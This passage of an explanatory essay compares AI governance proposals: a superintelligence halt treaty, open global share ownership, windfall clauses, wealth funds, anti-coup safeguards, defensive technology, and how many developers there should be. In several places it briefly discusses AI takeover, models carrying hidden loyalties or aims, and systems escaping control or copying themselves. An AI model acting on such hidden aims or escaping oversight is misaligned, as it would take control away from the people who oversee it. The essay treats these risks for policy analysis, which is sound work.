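The draft also assumes that existing models can't contribute much to building a superintelligence, which may no longer be true. Scher and colleagues thought it was probably true in 2025, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new models. If Anthropic is right that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research in August 2026, inspectors would also have to check how people were using existing models, which is considerably harder.

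Whether a country would want to cheat depends on what it believes about control. Suppose a government counts the present situation as 0, sole possession of a controllable superintelligence as +100 and loss of control as −1,000. If it thinks the probability of losing control is *p*, and that it could cheat unnoticed, cheating has an expected value of

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*.

This is positive when *p* is below about 9%. With these invented values, a government that accepted the institute's view of the danger would keep the treaty even without monitoring, while one that put the risk at 2% would cheat unless it expected to be caught. Inspections matter most for governments that doubt the danger, which are also the least likely to sign. The treaty's one other incentive for them is that members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members normally could not.

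### Who would hold the power?

A halt strong enough to work would give its enforcers a great deal of power. Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide which AI research the world may do, and they could amend the treaty without other members' consent. Any country without a seat on the council could lose its data centres for breaking rules it had little part in writing. Inside each country, officials would track researchers and inspect private facilities, and an authoritarian government might use the same powers against its critics.

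Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the race is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Scher and colleagues would also limit the inspectors' powers, make them share authority across countries, and require a public justification for every attack on a suspected project.

The comparison is persuasive if the only alternative is a race to superintelligence. It is less persuasive if the alternative is a policy such as binding audits, which would concentrate less power but also prevent less. Enforcing the treaty would be less intrusive than monitoring everyone for signs of terrorism. Advanced chips are expensive and come from a handful of suppliers, so inspectors could leave most people alone. This depends on the research ban preventing advances that would let people train such systems on a home computer.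 If that became possible, a government would have to choose between abandoning the halt and watching ordinary citizens.

### Could a pause make things worse?

Bostrom warns that a pause could do harm if it exempted the armed forces, because dangerous work might move into secret programmes. The treaty has no such exemption, but it would allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, including military and intelligence sites. This would make it easier for governments to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would naturally do so at these sites.

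A pause that stops training but not chip production can also make training more dangerous when it resumes. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year during a five-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be 32 times as large as the last run before the pause. Developers would then skip the intermediate systems they might have learned from. The draft treaty would let the council cap chip production, although Scher and colleagues proposed this mainly to stop a country from leaving the treaty and quickly building a superintelligence.

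The hardest choice is when to stop. Bostrom would wait until researchers can study the finished system, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop before it exists. They argue that nobody can predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities, and that once such a system exists, governments would have to control every use of it as well as its training. People who give up on an early pause can try again, though perhaps with less support, but they may not get a second chance after a late pause because the system could already be out of control. This favours stopping early for anyone who doubts that developers would recognise the last safe moment, provided the pause can last long enough for people to learn something from it.

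## What policies follow from a concern with outcomes?

A ban or a pause limits what people may build. People who worry mainly about what kind of world superintelligence would lead to also want to settle who will own it, who can give it orders, how well others can defend themselves and which decisions people can later undo. Most of their policies would apply even if AI development continued.

### Selling shares to the world

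In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues that people and governments all over the world should be able to buy shares in a company that builds AGI, or AI with roughly human-level general ability. He wants to prevent one country or a few owners from taking nearly all the gains, and to give rival countries less reason to race or resort to sabotage.

In his most detailed example, a single American company sells three classes of share. All three pay out part of the profits, but they carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with the thousand-vote shares going to founders and other important parties. Investors from rival powers would be welcome, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

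The American government could still stop the company from releasing a dangerous system, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. It might be tempted to break that promise once the company was enormously valuable, so Bostrom suggests ways to make breaking it harder. The company could put some of its data centres abroad. Other countries could also hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. Halting them would take two-thirds of the key holders, so no country could do it alone.

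Bostrom compares this model with three others.

| Model | Who would own the project | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national project, like the Manhattan Project | One country | It could move fast | It would exclude about 96% of the world's people if the country were the United States |
| An international laboratory, like CERN | Member states | Many countries would take part | It would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies |
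| An international consortium, like the satellite organisation Intelsat | Member states, with votes roughly in line with their investments | It might seem more legitimate than a company | It would need a treaty and a great deal of public money |
| Open global investment | Anyone who can afford shares | It would use company law that already exists | Poor people would have little say |

None of these models would stop other countries from running their own projects. The Soviet Union, for example, set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat.

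Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and a value close to 1 means one person owns everything. If Americans owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Ownership would therefore be slightly more equal under open investment, and taxes on the profits would spread the gains further.

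This comparison is less favourable if it covers votes as well as profits. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one each, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes (1,000 ÷ 1,099). Bostrom says his voting numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread too. The village girl in Azerbaijan would also have no money to invest. Charities and governments could buy shares on her behalf, as Bostrom suggests, but the model does not require them to.

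In an introductory note to a later version, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction. Large AI developers such as Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public. In practice, his argument mostly gives governments a reason not to nationalise AI companies.

### Sharing an AI windfall

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits they earn. The payment depends on a company's yearly profit as a share of world output, and the rates rise in steps like those of an income tax. In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion.

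| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488 billion** |

The company would give away almost 10% of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each, enough to pay for a lot of malaria treatment but not to replace anyone's wages. If the company's profit were half of world output, it would owe about $5,800 per person. The clause would support people who had lost their jobs only if one company's profits were enormous, or if the money went mainly to the poorest.

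A company might sign such a promise because it costs little while a windfall is unlikely. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Even with very optimistic assumptions about a company's prospects, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected present cost at only 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The company would gain goodwill immediately and pay much later, if at all. But the promise would become more expensive as a windfall became more likely, so companies need to sign early.

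A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a firm that had not signed. The clause could address this by counting the profits of all subsidiaries and treating the sale price as profit. It is less clear who would collect the money from a company whose AI had made it more powerful than the courts. The small payments that start at 0.1% of world output would make it harder for the company to argue that it had never agreed to be bound, but they would not help if it no longer had to obey the courts.

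In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth from AI, according to Moneywise. The fund would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers grants of up to $100,000 for research on them. The company has also discussed donating up to 5% of its shares to the federal government to help start the fund. OpenAI and the government had not agreed on final terms when The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* appeared.

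If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each of 340 million Americans. If the company became a hundred times as valuable, the stake would be worth about $15,000 per person. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that 5% is either based on hype or far too little to make up for the damage, and that the incentives are perverse either way. For example, a government that owned part of an AI company would lose money by restricting it. The fund would also give nothing to people outside the United States, although they would share the risk.

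Nobody knows how large the gains will be or how many jobs will disappear. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* therefore suggests that tax rates or dividends could change with measurable signs of disruption, such as a fall in the share of income that goes to workers. A government could agree on the formula now without predicting which future it will face.

### Making a coup harder

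Money would not protect people from a ruler with an obedient army of machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards against each of the three routes to a coup they describe.

- **Machines loyal to a leader.** Developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and governments should forbid officials from using them for partisan ends. Armed forces should buy from several suppliers, and no one person should command enough military AI to seize the state.
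- **Hidden loyalties.** Independent experts should examine models, their training data and the code that trained them. Security should be strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with a system.
- **Exclusive access.** Developers should disclose what their systems can do and how they are using their computing power. They should also share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has them to itself.

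These measures would restore some of the protection that a society loses when a plotter no longer needs thousands of helpers. An officer who wanted to misuse the army's machines would have to compromise several suppliers and evade several auditors. But if all the suppliers built their products on the same model, a single hidden loyalty in that model could compromise them all.

The main difficulty is that the safeguards would restrain some of the people who would have to adopt them. A president may not want limits on whom the army's machines obey, but one who expects to lose office one day has reason to fear what a successor could do with the same machines. Limits, like plans to share the winnings of a race, are easier to agree on while nobody knows who would benefit without them.

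### Building defences before weapons

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. It is a natural response to the fear that a superintelligence could help almost anyone make a weapon of mass destruction.

People could defend against engineered viruses by controlling the equipment that makes DNA, checking customers' orders for dangerous sequences and helping police find groups that plan attacks. Nielsen agrees that such measures are important. He worries that dangers may arrive too suddenly for people to respond, which is a reason to build the defences now.

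Several defences can together stop nearly all attacks even if none of them is excellent. If three measures each stop 80% of attacks and they fail independently, only 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%, of attacks get past all three. Real defences might fail together, especially if a superintelligence helped an attacker plan a way around all of them.

Nielsen describes two cases in which people have kept a dangerous technology from being built. Some scientists had been working towards mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of normal biological molecules and might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Many of them have since publicly given up the work and explained the danger. In the other case, Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. At least two people later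 produced plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

The second case is more encouraging for a world with superintelligence, because controls on materials can work even after the knowledge has spread. The first case depended on a small group of scientists who all chose to stop. Neither method would work against a weapon that anybody could make from ordinary materials.

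Nobody can prepare a specific defence against a weapon that nobody has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which is useful here because food stores, backup power and spare hospital beds help people recover from many kinds of disaster. Resilience is less useful against a weapon that could kill almost everyone. Some people propose enhancing human brains to help people keep up with AI, but Nielsen thinks this would probably make matters worse, because cleverer people would also be better at finding dangerous technologies.

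### Keeping later choices open

If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, governments will have to make many important decisions quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends several ways to prepare:

- spread data centres and the production of chips across democratic countries;
- make it more likely that the politicians and executives with the most power over AI are competent and accountable;
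- build and test AI tools that help people to negotiate and make decisions;
- remove rules that would needlessly prevent governments from using such tools;
- start designing laws on digital minds and on property in space.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem of slow procedures with the American drug regulator's meeting on a Covid vaccine. The meeting took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice. If technology moved ten times as fast, a one-month delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

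Another way to avoid permanent mistakes is to make decisions temporary. A law on the rights of digital minds could lapse after a fixed time unless legislators renewed it, so they would have to look at the evidence again. If change came ten times faster than it does now, a law that would normally last 20 years should perhaps lapse after two. International bodies can change too. Bostrom notes that the United States dominated Intelsat at first, but other countries gradually gained more power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which draws heavily on Intelsat, also aims to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

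Some decisions, however, should be hard to change. A company's promise to share its windfall is worthless if the company can cancel it after it wins, and foreign investors would not rely on a guarantee that was about to expire. It is reasonable to make limits on power and promises to share wealth hard to break, and to keep rules easy to revise where people still know little, as they do about the minds of machines. Expiry dates would not stop a dictator, who could renew any law that suited him.

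### What if people lost control anyway?

Control-focused writers can object that none of these policies would matter if a superintelligence took over. The table compares what each policy would do if people lost control with what it would add if they kept control.

| Policy | If people lost control | If people kept control |
|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | The shares would be worthless | More countries would share the profits and have some say |
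| Windfall clause or wealth fund | Nobody could collect the money | People could have an income without a job |
| Safeguards against coups | They would not restrain the machine, although the audits might have exposed it earlier | A few people would find it harder to seize power with obedient machines |
| Defensive technology | It might stop a weaker system, but probably not a superintelligence | People would be safer from terrorists and hostile states |
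| Decisions that expire | Nobody would be able to revise them | People could correct early mistakes |

The objection is therefore largely right that these policies could do little after a takeover. Defensive technology is a partial exception, because clean air protects people from an engineered virus whether a cult or a machine releases it. Secure computers would also make it harder for an AI to copy itself or take over equipment.

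However, some of these policies could make a takeover less likely. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and either could raise its chance to 60% by neglecting safety. If the winner gets 100 units and the loser nothing, the extra 10 percentage points are worth 10 units. If each country owns shares in the other's project, so that the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, the extra points are worth only 4 units. A country that puts the danger of neglecting safety at 5 units would neglect it in the first case but not the second.

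The numbers are invented. Countries also care about military power, which dividends would not give them. Bostrom accepts that open investment would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects. He claims only that it might make those projects smaller or less urgent, and that rivals might be more willing to step back if they became convinced racing was extremely dangerous.

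Safeguards against coups could also help, because a human coup might give misaligned machines an opening, as the reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* suggests.

### Where the two approaches agree

The same outside audit could uncover an AI's hidden aims or its secret loyalty to a person or group, so people who fear a hostile machine and people who fear a dictator both have reason to want audits. If companies disclosed how they used their computing power, outsiders could notice a reckless training run or a secret project that served only the chief executive.

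Both groups may also want outsiders to work within AI companies. Bostrom suggests placing government representatives there, because the technology might change faster than governments can write new regulations. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a similar job for safety. Some proposals explicitly combine the two concerns. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI's document includes both plans for containing rogue AI and payments to citizens.

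International coordination could also serve both purposes. Countries that trusted one another to keep an agreement could slow down without fear of losing, and they could use the same negotiations to settle how to share the gains.

Supporters of the two approaches might still disagree about the details. Someone who cares only about keeping a machine under control could accept auditors who report in secret to the president, but someone who fears a coup would want them to report to the legislature, the courts and perhaps other countries, since the president might be planning it.

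### Where they conflict

Sharing the gains could weaken support for slowing down. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose any attempt to seize the company, but they would have the same reason to oppose a ban that made their shares worthless. Citizens who received a yearly payment from an AI fund might oppose a ban too. In the version with a single company, Bostrom also suggests subsidies, tax breaks and fewer regulations to help the company build AGI first, which is close to the opposite of what Scher and colleagues want.

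The most serious conflict is about how many projects there should be. A single project could pause to make its system safer without a competitor overtaking it, but whoever controlled it might have power over everybody. The table illustrates this choice, assuming that each project has a 5% chance of losing control of its system. It also assumes that one group of plotters has a 10% chance of bringing each project under its influence, and needs a majority of the projects to seize power. All these chances are independent.

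| Number of projects | At least one loses control | Plotters capture a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.9% |

With these numbers, going from one project to five nearly eliminates the danger of a coup but makes it more than four times as likely that at least one system escapes. Competition might also raise the 5% figure by encouraging each project to cut corners. But several well-behaved systems might be able to contain one that escaped, as Agar hopes. If so, having more projects would be less dangerous than it appears from the table.

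Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend against centralising development unless other risks make it necessary, and want strong protection against coups if development is centralised. Forethought's proposal favours an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, provided the project also makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several.

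If everyone can use the best AI, no small group has a decisive advantage, but a terrorist can use it too. Companies can keep access broad and still limit misuse by letting people use a system without downloading it. They can then refuse dangerous requests and withdraw access from people who abuse it. This gives a company more power than releasing the system for download would, so outsiders would have to check whom it was refusing and whether it was keeping a better system for itself.

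Releasing models for anyone to download and leaving development to a single project are both hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and people may be unable to take power back from a project that already dominates the world. While it is unclear which danger is greater, the safest course is probably to have a few closely audited developers that offer wide access to their systems but do not release the most dangerous ones for download. Governments could still merge the developers if competition became too reckless, or license more of them if one began to dominate.
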